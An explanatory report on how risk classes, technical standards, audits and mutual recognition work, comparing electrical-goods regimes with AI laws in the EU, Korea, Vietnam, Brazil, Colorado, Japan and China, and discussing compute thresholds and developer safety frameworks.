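# Shared Risk Classes and Audit Standards for AI as a Basis for International Cooperation

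## Risk classes, standards and audits: what each one does

Many governments regulate products by risk. They sort products into classes, impose heavier duties on the riskier classes, and require someone to check that makers have met those duties. Governments have recently begun to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) this way. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has four risk tiers, and other countries have drawn up their own classes. If countries classified and checked AI systems in compatible ways, European Union regulators could accept a finding made in South Korea, and governments could write agreements that rely on such findings.

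That would take five linked elements. A *risk class* decides which duties apply to a system. A *technical standard*, a specification published by a standards body, turns those duties into requirements a person can check. An assessor checks the system against them. *Accreditation* formally confirms that the assessor is competent and impartial. Finally, another country may accept the result instead of repeating the check. The general name for this checking is *conformity assessment*. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines it as a demonstration that specified requirements are fulfilled.

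All five links already exist for household electrical goods, and an electric kettle shows how they fit together.

### A kettle in Australia

Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity, most simply by multiplying the two. If one kettle in 100,000 seriously burns somebody each year, a country with five million kettles should expect 50 serious burns a year. A second defect that is ten times rarer but burns down the house would cause five fires a year, and most people would want that defect fixed first.

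Regulators seldom do this sum for each product. Instead, they list types of product and give each type a risk level. The Electrical Equipment Safety System (EESS) in Australia and New Zealand has three levels, for high, medium and low risk. Under the definitions in EESS's *In-scope electrical equipment definitions, and risk levels* (2021), a kettle is a "liquid heating appliance", meaning a portable household device that holds no more than ten litres and heats liquid for drinks, cooking or humidifying a room. Anything that fits this description is Level 3, high risk. Small differences in design can change a product's level. For example, an air conditioner is Level 3 if its refrigerant is flammable and Level 2 otherwise.

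According to EESS's *In-Scope Electrical Equipment*, Level 1 is the default and covers everything not on the other two lists, including equipment of "unknown risk", and regulators can later move a type of equipment up or down. So a new kind of appliance starts with the lightest duties. That is tolerable for a new kitchen gadget but would be harder to defend for a new kind of AI model, whose unknown risks may be severe.

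The supplier's duties depend on the class. A supplier of Level 1 equipment keeps documents showing that the product meets the relevant standard. At Level 2 the supplier must also register the product and be able to produce a compliance folder within ten days. At Level 3 the supplier needs a certificate from an outside body. Equipment at every level must be electrically safe and meet its standard, so the class mainly changes how much proof the supplier must provide. In AI law the substantive requirements themselves can grow with the class, as they do under the EU's AI Act.

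An inspector can't measure "electrically safe", so the scheme needs its second link, a standard. For kettles, it names AS/NZS 60335.2.15. *Discerning signal from noise* (2023), a Schwartz Reisman Institute paper for Canada's standards council, explains that standards are usually voluntary and become mandatory when a law or regulation enforces them. A standard is also supposed to leave open who does the checking. ANSI, the American standards institute, carries guidance on this "neutrality principle", under which a manufacturer, a buyer or an independent body should all be able to apply the same text. A country can therefore adopt a standard without adopting anyone else's view of who should check compliance.

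Under EESS's *Level 3*, the supplier of a Level 3 kettle must obtain a certificate of conformity from a recognised outside certifier, register the kettle in a national database, declare that it is safe and meets the standard, pay a fee and put the regulatory mark on it. Certificates normally last five years, and the registration expires with the certificate.

Certifiers are themselves generally assessed through accreditation. National accreditation bodies judge the competence of laboratories and certifiers, and have an arrangement for accepting one another's judgements. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), has run that arrangement, bringing together the work of two older ones. UKAS, the British accreditation body, describes the principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Accreditation is evidence of the assessor's competence but not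 of the standard's quality, so a competent laboratory applying a poor standard will still certify poor products.

### The same kettle in Japan and Europe

Japan also sorts electrical goods by risk, but into two classes. *Procedures of the Notifying Suppliers based on the Act*, from Japan's economy ministry (METI), counts 457 types of product as of March 2019. It treats 116 as especially liable to cause hazards, and these need a certificate from an assessor registered with the government. The other 341 need only the supplier's own inspection. The Cabinet of Japan's *Order for Enforcement of the Electrical Appliances and Materials Safety Act* (1962), as amended to 2012, puts kettles in this larger, less dangerous group.

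The European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU* (2014), which covers most equipment that runs on mains voltage, does not require an outside assessor for any product. Its reasoning is that the manufacturer is best placed to assess the product because it knows the design and production process in detail. If the manufacturer follows a *harmonised standard*, meaning a European standard cited in the EU's Official Journal, the product is presumed to meet the legal safety objectives that the standard covers. The manufacturer then signs a declaration and affixes the CE mark.

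Australia treats a kettle as a high-risk product that needs an outside certificate, Japan treats it as lower-risk, and Europe lets the manufacturer approve it alone. The rules differ because regulators disagree about how far to trust manufacturers and where outside checks are worth the cost. Australia and Japan do agree on plug-in power adaptors, which both put in their strictest class.

The standards differ too. METI warns that neither a CE mark nor the American UL mark satisfies the Japanese law. Suppliers may use either traditional Japanese standards or standards derived from those of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), with deviations. METI attributes the deviations mainly to Japan's household wiring, which seldom has earthed sockets and runs at a lower voltage. A foreign test that ignored these differences would not test products under the conditions found in Japanese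 homes.

Manufacturers can still avoid much of the repetition. IECEE, the IEC's system for assessing electrical equipment, runs a scheme in which a laboratory tests a product once against the international standard, and certifiers in other member countries use the report to issue their own approvals. If a country's standard differs from the international one, the country declares the difference and the laboratory can take it into account. A European commission ran the scheme before the IEC took it over in 1985, according to IECEE's *An international system for mutual acceptance of test reports and certificates*. Members had to agree roughly on how to test a product such as a kettle, but not on whether it is high-risk.

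### Who checks, and what they check

The ISO/IEC vocabulary classifies assessors by their relation to what they assess. In a *first-party* assessment, the provider checks its own product. A *second party* has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. A *third party* is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. If a provider hires a consultant to check its product but controls the work, the assessment is still first-party. ISO/IEC count regulators who protect consumers as representatives of users, so their checks are second-party. A government institute that tests AI models for the public's benefit is therefore probably a second party too.

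The result is called a *declaration* when a first party issues it and a *certificate* when a third party does, and neither is a legal guarantee.

What the assessor looks at also matters. A *test* determines a characteristic of an object by a set procedure. For example, a laboratory applies a high voltage to a kettle to see whether the insulation holds. An *audit* gathers information and judges it against requirements fixed beforehand. Its object is often an organisation, so an auditor might examine whether a factory checks its kettles, keeps records and acts on faults. The Japanese rules for the more dangerous goods allow a combination, in which the assessor tests samples of the product and examines the factory's inspection equipment.

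The two kinds of evidence can lead to different conclusions, since a well-run factory may make a badly designed kettle, and a good sample may come from a factory whose quality is about to slip. The gap is wider for AI because the tests are less mature. In *AI Certification* (2024), Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's national accreditation body distinguish certifying a company's *management system* for AI, meaning its procedures for developing and running such systems, from certifying an AI product. They argue that the procedures for both kinds of certification are largely in place, but that agreed measurements are missing. For example, they find no agreed threshold for how much bias in a dataset is too much or when a model counts as robust, and no standard way to measure either. They conclude that for complex models whose workings nobody can interpret directly, certifying the management system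 is "the only trust anchor available".

Accreditors have some professional interest in finding the existing framework sufficient, but their own account leaves a large gap in it. Without agreed measurements, an accredited auditor can confirm that a company follows a sensible process but can say much less about whether the resulting model is safe.

### Three ways to connect two countries' rules

*Harmonisation* makes the rules or standards the same. EU members have done this for kettles, and none of them may block a kettle that complies with the common directive. Under *mutual recognition*, each country keeps its own rules and accepts the other's assessment results. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes such agreements as formal recognition of each other's testing, inspection, certification or accreditation. A *mapping* is only a table of correspondences. It might show that an "electric kettle"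 in the Japanese order is a "liquid heating appliance" at Level 3 in Australia. This would be useful to an exporter, but it would not oblige officials in either country to accept anything.

In practice, mutual recognition requires some harmonisation. IECEE calls it essential to its scheme that national standards be "reasonably harmonized" with the international ones, since a country cannot use a report on the wrong test.

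People often fail to distinguish these terms. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025), a report from a Montreal centre on AI policy, treats harmonisation and interoperability as effectively one concept, simplifying a crowded field of rules. That is reasonable for a company dealing with overlapping frameworks, but it hides the difference that matters to a government, which is how much each option commits it to.

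### Four reasons to share the chain

The most familiar reason is to avoid duplicate checks. A company that sells in ten countries would rather pay for one assessment than ten, and Kuch and Kirmes present accreditation as the way World Trade Organization members can treat foreign results as equivalent to their own. This mainly requires countries to accept each other's certificates, with standards similar enough to make the certificates meaningful and accreditation to make them credible. Common risk classes aren't necessary, because if one country requires a certificate and another only a declaration, the same test report can support both.

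Countries may also want to stop one another from using weaker rules to attract companies. Faveri and colleagues call it "regulatory venue shopping" when companies seek out such rules, and they list preventing it among the purposes of consistent regulation. Kettle makers have little room to do this, because a kettle has to meet the rules of the country where it is sold, wherever it is made. AI developers have more room, because some of the risk arises while a company is building and testing a model, before any sale, and rules on that stage bind only where the company does the work. Preventing undercutting therefore requires countries to have similarly strict classes and duties. Accepting one another's certificates without a shared minimum of strictness could make the problem worse, because a company could go to the most lenient assessor in the group and then sell in every member country. IECEE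 guards against this by having members assess the competence of one another's laboratories and certifiers. According to IECEE's *Taking conformity assessment further* (2019), mutual recognition "rests on the confidence" that this builds.

A third use is in warnings. When authorities in one EU country find dangerous electrical equipment that may have spread beyond their borders, they must inform the European Commission and the other member states. If the maker fails to correct the fault and the authorities restrict sales, they must identify the product, its origin and the risk in their notice, and state whether the product failed the safety objectives or the standard itself was deficient. This last detail matters because a deficient standard puts every product built to it under suspicion. Such a system needs shared definitions of products, harms and failures, but not shared auditors. If full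 harmonisation is out of reach, a careful mapping between countries' definitions might be enough. Warnings about AI incidents would also need shared or mapped definitions, because a warning about a "serious" failure in a "high-risk" system is hard to act on if the recipient uses both terms differently.

The most demanding reason is to verify promises between states. Two governments might each promise to stop companies from releasing models above a certain level of capability until an outside body has tested them. They would need a common *threshold*, a measured value at which the stricter rules begin. If one government measured the computing power used in training and the other measured test scores, each could keep the promise by its own measure and break it by the other's. Differences in class that do little harm to trade in kettles would make such an agreement unworkable.

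They would also need verification that both sides trust, and the vocabulary of product safety is of limited help here. A third party in the ISO/IEC sense is independent of the provider but not necessarily of the provider's government, from which accreditation bodies often draw their authority. This does little harm with kettles, because a sceptical importing country can buy one and take it apart. A foreign government cannot do that with an AI model that a company has not released. The nearest tool in the existing system is the *peer assessment* that IECEE's members practise, in which representatives of other bodies in an agreement examine a member body. Between rival states, that would mean letting the other side's experts watch the auditors at work and perhaps see the model.

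## How countries sort AI uses into risk classes

An auditor can't start work until someone has decided which risk class a system belongs to. Most AI laws classify a system by its purpose rather than its technology, because the same software can group holiday photographs by face or pick a suspect out of a crowd.

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules of this kind. It puts most duties on the *provider*, the company that develops a system and brings it to market under its own name, and fewer on the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, shows a pyramid of four risk levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The pyramid simplifies the law, which has providers work through a series of questions that can place a system on two levels at once.

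### Practices the EU bans

A provider must first check whether the Act bans its system. The Act prohibits harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, and predicting that a particular person will commit a crime based on profiling alone. It also prohibits scraping faces from the internet or CCTV to build recognition databases, reading emotions at work or in school, and sorting people by biometric data to deduce certain protected characteristics. Police may use AI to identify people in public places in real time in only a few situations, such as a search for a missing person. These eight bans have applied since February 2025. A ninth took effect on 2 December 2026 and covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented.

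An AI system allowed under an exception to a ban is usually classified as high-risk, according to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). For example, an employer may not use AI to find out which workers are bored. It may use AI to read emotions for medical or safety reasons, but that system is high-risk.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the first substantive amendment to the Act, adds the newest ban. It prohibits selling a system intended to produce such images. It also prohibits selling a general image generator if users can reliably get such images from it without significant technical changes, the provider could have foreseen this, and the provider has not installed reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system to produce such images.

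The same image generator can move into or out of the banned class as its filters get worse or better. Under the amendment, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. A foreign regulator could probably recognise a social-scoring product from its marketing material, but it would have to test an image generator's safeguards to class it, and retest them as people found new ways around them.

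### AI inside regulated products

Under the EU's AI Act, an AI system that is not banned can be high-risk for either of two reasons. One concerns products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is one of these products, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess the product.

A kettle that uses AI to control its temperature would not qualify, because the EU directive on household electrical goods never requires an outside assessor. A kettle with a wireless connection falls under the rules for radio equipment, which sometimes require an outside assessment. But since the 2026 amendment, that assessment doesn't count if it is required only for reasons that don't affect health or safety, such as radio interference.

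The Act therefore relies on product regulators' existing judgements about where outside checks are worth the cost. This is convenient for the EU, but a country that copied the EU's wording and kept its own product law would get a different set of high-risk systems. For example, an AI kettle could be high-risk in Australia because kettles there need an outside certificate.

European Union lawmakers also tightened the definition of "safety component". Under the amendment, a component qualifies if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Features that solely assist users, improve performance or add convenience do not qualify, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. Software that decides when a lift's doors may close therefore qualifies, but software that sends lifts to the busiest floors probably does not. Orrick's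 *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes this as a narrower test. The test may exclude fewer systems than it appears to, because the exception for dangerous failures is broad.

AI safety components in machinery can still be high-risk under the EU's AI Act, but most of the Act's duties no longer apply to them directly. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements with a consistent level of protection to the EU's machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. By 2 August 2027, it must also specify where other product laws protect people well enough to replace particular AI Act duties. Two products classed as high-risk may therefore have to meet requirements from different laws, and a foreign authority would need to know which laws apply to each.

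### The list of high-risk uses

The other reason a system can be high-risk is that its purpose appears on a list in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under the annex only if it is meant for one of the 25 uses listed there. An AI system that plans school bus routes, for instance, is not on the list, because the education uses are deciding on admissions, evaluating what students have learned, judging what level of education suits a person, and detecting prohibited behaviour such as cheating.

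The Commission's draft guidelines spend nearly 150 pages on where the high-risk class begins and ends, mostly through examples:

- Scoring a person's credit is high-risk, but scoring a company's is not. This holds even if the assessment looks at an owner who is backing the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.
- A border gate that compares a traveller's face with the photograph in the passport chip is only verifying an identity, so it is not high-risk. If the gate also compares the face with a criminal database, it is.
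- Tracking a suspect by a red scarf uses no biometric data and is outside the biometrics entry. Tracking the same suspect by gait, against a stored profile, is inside it.
- An accounting firm that uses AI to detect money laundering is meeting its own legal obligations. It is not acting for the police, so its system is not high-risk as a law enforcement tool.

An engineer could apply most of these distinctions without a lawyer, which is an advantage, but they don't always match the level of risk. For example, a camera system that tracks people by their red scarves can also lead police to the wrong person.

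The purpose the provider intends for a system determines its risk class. The provider must settle this purpose before the system goes on the market, and authorities look for it in the instructions, advertising and technical documents. Human oversight is one of the duties that a high-risk system has to meet. Putting a human in charge of the final decision does not by itself lower the class, because the system's purpose stays the same.

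A general chatbot is harder to classify because it has no single purpose. The European Commission proposes treating a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. Ruling out recruitment in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows the system ranking job applicants.

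On this reading, many general assistants would be high-risk until their providers rewrote their terms and marketing. Two identical chatbots could fall into different classes because one company had drafted its documents more carefully. A customer who turned the lower-class chatbot into a recruitment tool would take on the provider's duties. The original provider would normally have to help with documentation and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The customer might then be responsible for a model it could not properly examine.

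### The exemption for minor tasks

Some systems on the Annex III list do very little. Article 6(3) lets a provider take such a system out of the high-risk class if it meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already finished;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the human assessment without proper human review;
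- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

The idea behind all four is that the system does not materially influence a decision. The exemption does not cover AI in regulated products.

Small differences in what a system does can decide whether it is exempt. In one of the European Commission's examples, a system can be exempt if it scans visa files, turns them into text, sorts documents into fixed folders and marks exact duplicates. It can't be exempt as a narrow procedural task if it also labels documents "useful" or "less useful", hides some of them or suggests what the official should do next. Similarly, showing a benefits officer the relevant law is preparatory work, but recommending a decision on the case is not.

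Once a system meets one of the conditions, the law treats it as posing no significant risk, even if some risk remains, and the provider does not have to show separately that it is harmless. The Commission therefore reads the conditions narrowly. It also assesses connected systems as a whole, so a company can't split a recruitment tool into small procedural modules and exempt each one. The same applies to a group of AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

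A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, whichever condition it meets. *Profiling* means the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Grouping people by age or height isn't necessarily profiling, because the definition requires some prediction, assessment or judgement.

Profiling rules out the exemption even when the person profiled is not the one the decision is about. The Commission gives the example of a tool that compares recruiters' decisions with past practice to find inconsistencies. This tool might meet the condition on patterns in past decisions, but if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics, it is profiling them and stays high-risk. Many of the most contentious uses on the list, such as ranking job applicants or scoring borrowers, consist of evaluating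 people, so the exemption is mainly useful for clerical tools.

The provider decides for itself whether the exemption applies. It must write down its reasoning before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can demand the reasoning, reclassify the system and fine a provider that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The 2026 amendment shortened the registration. The database entry still shows which condition the provider relied on, but no longer has to summarise why the provider thinks the system meets it. This makes the database less useful to a foreign regulator that wants to know how strictly companies apply the test.

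### Transparency duties and everything else

The provider and deployer must then check the Act's transparency rules, which have mostly applied since 2 August 2026. People must be able to learn that they are dealing with an AI system. Deployers must label deepfakes and certain other AI-generated content, and tell people when they use emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment left most of these dates unchanged, except that providers of generative systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to mark their output in a machine-readable way. The Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties on 20 July (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*).

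An emotion-recognition system can be high-risk under the EU's rules and also have a transparency duty. The pyramid is therefore misleading when it shows transparency duties as a "limited risk" level below high risk. Anyone mapping the EU's classes onto another country's should treat transparency duties separately from the risk level.

Everything else is minimal-risk and has no duties specific to its class. Like Australia's default level for electrical goods, this class includes uses that nobody has yet thought to list. All providers and deployers must still take some measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but the amendment does not require them to guarantee any particular level of it. The Act also has separate rules for the general-purpose models that many AI systems are built on, with extra duties for the most capable ones.

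### When the high-risk duties begin

Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet, including risk management, data quality checks, technical documentation and human oversight. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start for Annex III systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, mainly because European standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes for the amendment, 57 against and 174 abstentions. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the Annex III duties would have started.

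A provider that lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch early. It also means that two high-risk systems on sale in 2029 may have undergone very different amounts of checking, and a foreign buyer would need to know when each was first sold to tell them apart.

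The guidance is unfinished too. The Commission published its draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

### Korea, Vietnam and Brazil

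South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, has one main class, "high-impact AI". It covers systems that are used in a listed area and can significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The areas include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, lending, public services, school assessment and the use of biometric data in criminal investigations. The government can add areas by presidential decree.

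Many of these areas match the EU's, but the legal test is different. In the EU, a system with a listed purpose is high-risk unless the provider can show that an exemption applies. In Korea, a system in a listed area is high-impact only if its effect is significant, so a company can argue that its system falls outside the class. Korean companies make this judgement themselves first and can ask the science ministry to confirm it. The ministry's answer is more useful to a foreign regulator than the company's opinion because it comes from a reviewer with no commercial interest. Companies with high-impact systems must manage risk, explain results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. The Korean law has no class of banned practices.

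Vietnam's AI law took effect in March 2026 and sorts systems into three tiers. A system is high-risk if it could significantly harm life, health, legal rights, public interests or national security. It is medium-risk if it could confuse, influence or manipulate users who don't realise they are dealing with AI or its output. The rest are low-risk. Providers classify their own systems and must notify the science ministry of any that are high-risk or medium-risk.

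These definitions are very broad, since almost any widely used system could harm somebody's legal rights in some circumstances. To make the top tier more predictable, the law requires the prime minister to issue a list of high-risk systems and identify those that need an outside certificate before use. Vietnam's medium tier resembles the EU's transparency duties in content, but it is a separate tier that includes only systems that aren't already high-risk.

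Brazil's Senate passed its AI bill, number 2338 of 2023, in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies. Like the EU's text, the Senate's bans some uses as an "excessive risk" and lists others as high-risk. High-risk systems would need governance measures and an assessment of their effects on people's rights. The main difference is that Brazilian regulators could add uses to the list themselves by applying criteria in the bill, such as how severe the harm is and how many people it could affect.

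### Colorado's consequential decisions

Colorado took another approach in Senate Bill 24-205, which the governor signed in May 2024. The law defined an AI system as high-risk if it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. Consequential decisions were those that significantly affected whether, or on what terms, a person could get education, employment, lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services.

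The fields formed a closed list, but someone still had to judge whether a system was a "substantial factor" in a particular decision. For example, if a landlord's software scores tenants and the landlord usually, but not always, follows the score, lawyers could dispute whether the score is a substantial factor. The law excluded narrow procedural tasks and the detection of patterns in past decisions, in wording very close to two of the EU's four conditions.

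The bill dealt mainly with discrimination, which developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent. Deployers also had to assess the system's impact, notify people and offer an appeal against adverse decisions. Its eight fields did not include police identification, border control or the electricity grid, which are all on the EU's list. Legislators postponed the law in August 2025, before it had applied to anyone.

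### Japan and China

Japan does not sort AI uses into risk tiers. Its AI Promotion Act of 2025 sets up a government strategy for AI and lets officials investigate harmful cases and give advice, but it has no penalties. Existing laws still cover AI in particular sectors, such as medical devices. Japanese officials can accept a foreign test report on an AI system, but a foreign finding that the system is "high-risk" has no legal effect in Japan.

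China has no general AI law with tiers either, though it regulates AI more heavily. Under rules from 2022 and 2023, companies offering the public a service that can shape opinion or mobilise people must file their algorithms with the authorities and complete a security assessment. Sector regulators add their own requirements. These rules depend roughly on a service's possible influence on society, whereas the EU's list mostly covers decisions that affect individuals. The Chinese rules would clearly cover a public chatbot that discusses the news, for example, while a company's internal tool for ranking job applicants clearly falls under the European ones.

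China's AI Safety Governance Framework, first issued by a national standards committee in 2024, is guidance rather than law. The second version, from September 2025, sets out principles for grading the risk of an AI system by where people use it, how capable it is and how widely it is used. A grade does not by itself trigger any legal duty. The framework could still help in talks with other countries, because it gives Chinese officials terms for degrees of risk that the filing rules lack.

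### The designs compared

| Jurisdiction | What the rules sort | Who decides the class | Is the list closed? | What the class triggers | How it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Intended uses, and AI in regulated products | The provider; authorities can overrule it | Yes, with an exemption for minor tasks | A ban, or duties on risk, data, documents and oversight | The Commission can amend Annex III; new bans need legislation |
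| South Korea | Uses in listed areas that significantly affect life, safety or rights | The company, which can ask the ministry to confirm | No | Duties on risk, explanation, oversight and records | Presidential decree |
| Vietnam | Systems, by possible harm or deception | The provider, using the prime minister's list | The definition is open; the list narrows it | Notification for the upper two tiers; some high-risk systems need a certificate | The prime minister revises the list |
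| Brazil (Senate text) | Uses | The company; regulators can overrule it | No | A ban, or governance duties and an impact assessment | Regulators apply criteria in the bill |
| Colorado (as signed in 2024) | Systems that are a substantial factor in important decisions | Developers and deployers; the attorney general enforces | The eight fields are closed; "substantial factor" is open | Reasonable care, impact assessments, notices and appeals | Legislation |
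| Japan | Nothing under the AI law | Nobody | There is no list | No class-based duties; sector laws apply | New legislation or sector rules |
| China | Public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people | The provider files; the authorities review | No single list | Filing and a security assessment | New rules from regulators |

### Fixed lists and case-by-case judgment

A fixed list is predictable. A company can look up a system's class before it spends money on building it, and two auditors who read the same entry will usually agree. A foreign government can compare the list with its own, entry by entry. But a list will include some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, and it grows out of date as people find new uses for AI. In the EU, an unlisted dangerous use is classed as minimal-risk until the Commission acts.

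Case-by-case criteria adapt better to new technology, and Vietnam's definition of high risk covers systems that haven't been invented yet. But a company can't be sure which class its system belongs to until an official or a court has ruled, and officials in different countries may apply the same words differently. If Vietnam and Korea each had a class for "significant" harm to people's rights, they could use the same definition and still disagree about which systems it covers.

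All of these laws require judgement, but at different points. The EU's seemingly closed list still requires judgement about whether a use is exempt and what a chatbot is for, and the length of the Commission's guidelines suggests that much remained unclear. Vietnam starts with open criteria and makes them more specific through the prime minister's list. Korea combines a list of areas with a criterion, and offers advance rulings to companies that are unsure.

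The argument for a list is stronger when providers classify their own systems, as they do in most of these countries, because a provider saves money by choosing a lower class. An inspector can examine a recruitment tool to check the provider's claim that it does not rank applicants. Whether the tool significantly affects anyone's rights is a matter of judgment, so the inspector can dispute the provider's answer but cannot check it. Governments that want to rely on one another's classifications have good reason to prefer claims they can check.

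To keep the list in Annex III current, the Commission reviews it every year and can add, change or remove uses by a *delegated act*, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object, normally within three months. It can't add to the bans this way, so banning AI-generated intimate images took a full amendment. A presidential decree in Korea or a new list from Vietnam's prime minister could be quicker.

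Quick changes to a country's list of high-risk uses create problems for its foreign partners. Suppose two countries have agreed which of their high-risk uses correspond, and one of them then adds or removes a use. The agreement is wrong until somebody updates it, and a certificate issued in the meantime may rest on the wrong class. The partners would need to notify each other of every change early enough to decide whether they still accept each other's results.

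## How the most capable models are classed

Classes based on use fit general-purpose models poorly, because the same model can write code, answer chemistry questions and rank job applicants.

AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks with little human involvement, show the difficulty. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026), most agents share one basic design, a language model that can use other software. An agent that screens CVs is high-risk under the EU's AI Act because the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. An agent that writes, tests and deploys code is usually subject only to transparency duties, even though a model that is very good at writing code may also be very good at breaking into computers.

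Classifying models by use can also come too late, because a model can do harm before it is on the market if someone steals it or if it behaves dangerously during training.

The EU's separate rules for general-purpose models address both problems. If a firm builds a recruitment agent on another company's model, the firm must follow the rules for high-risk systems and the model's provider must follow the rules for models. The most capable models are classed as having "systemic risk" and face stricter rules. Their providers must test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

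To decide which models belong in such a class, a regulator needs to measure some property of the model itself. Governments have mostly chosen the amount of computation used to train it, while developers, in their own safety policies, mostly assess what it can do.

### Counting training compute

*Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. For a language model, a common estimate is:

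C = 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴, operations. With 20 trillion tokens, the estimate is 1.2 × 10²⁵.

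The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, so only the longer training run exceeds the threshold. The company would have to notify the European Commission, though it could argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

Both versions would fall far below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in California's 2025 law on frontier models. A model of this size would have to be trained on about 167 trillion tokens to reach it. South Korea's AI Basic Act also uses 10²⁶ for its safety duties, but adds conditions about how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is therefore in the EU's strictest class for models, but outside the corresponding classes in California and South Korea.

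A big advantage of compute is that a company can calculate it before training starts. An inspector with access to the data centre's records could also calculate it from the hardware and compare the result with the company's figure. For example, if 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the company keeps them 40% busy, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and reach the EU's line in about 29 days.

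Countries would still have to agree on how to count training compute. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion at a time, counting all of them would overstate its training compute tenfold. Countries would also need a common rule for training after the main run. The EU and California both count later fine-tuning.

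### What compute misses

*Distillation* is one way to get a capable model with little training compute. A developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a larger "teacher". Training a student with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens would take only 3 × 10²³ operations, about a thirtieth of the EU's threshold.

The AI Act tries to deal with this by counting the computation used to generate artificial training data. But if a teacher model with a trillion active parameters generates a trillion tokens of this data, at two operations per parameter per token, that adds only 2 × 10²⁴ operations. The student's total is still under a quarter of the threshold, even if training the teacher took more than 10²⁶ operations. Distillation doesn't always pass on all of a teacher's abilities, but a regulator can't tell from the student's compute how much of the teacher's ability it gained.

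Training compute also excludes the computation a model uses when people run it. A model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 2 × 10¹¹ operations to produce each token. A user might ask it for a 500-token answer, or let it reason for ten million tokens and try many approaches to a hard problem. The second use takes 20,000 times as much computation and may produce a far better result, but the model's training compute is the same. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) says that advances in reasoning can make new capabilities possible "without as much training" as before.

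Better training methods weaken the connection further. If they cut the compute needed for the same performance by two-thirds each year, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Models as dangerous as today's best would soon fall below a fixed threshold of 10²⁶. As chips get cheaper, more models that are no longer near the frontier would also exceed the EU's lower threshold. Governments can change their thresholds, but countries that share one would need to change it together.

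A compute threshold is still useful because the most capable models have generally needed very large training runs. It identifies most of the companies a regulator should look at, but it is a much weaker guide to what any one of their models can do.

### From a test result to a safeguard

A developer's *safety framework* links a model's capabilities to the precautions the developer takes. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains, the first version defined capability levels and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

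OpenAI's framework works similarly. The company first works out how a model could contribute to severe harm, meaning harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It then describes the capability that would make this harm more likely and chooses tests that should detect that capability. An internal safety group reviews the results and recommends safeguards. Leadership makes the decision, and a board committee oversees it.

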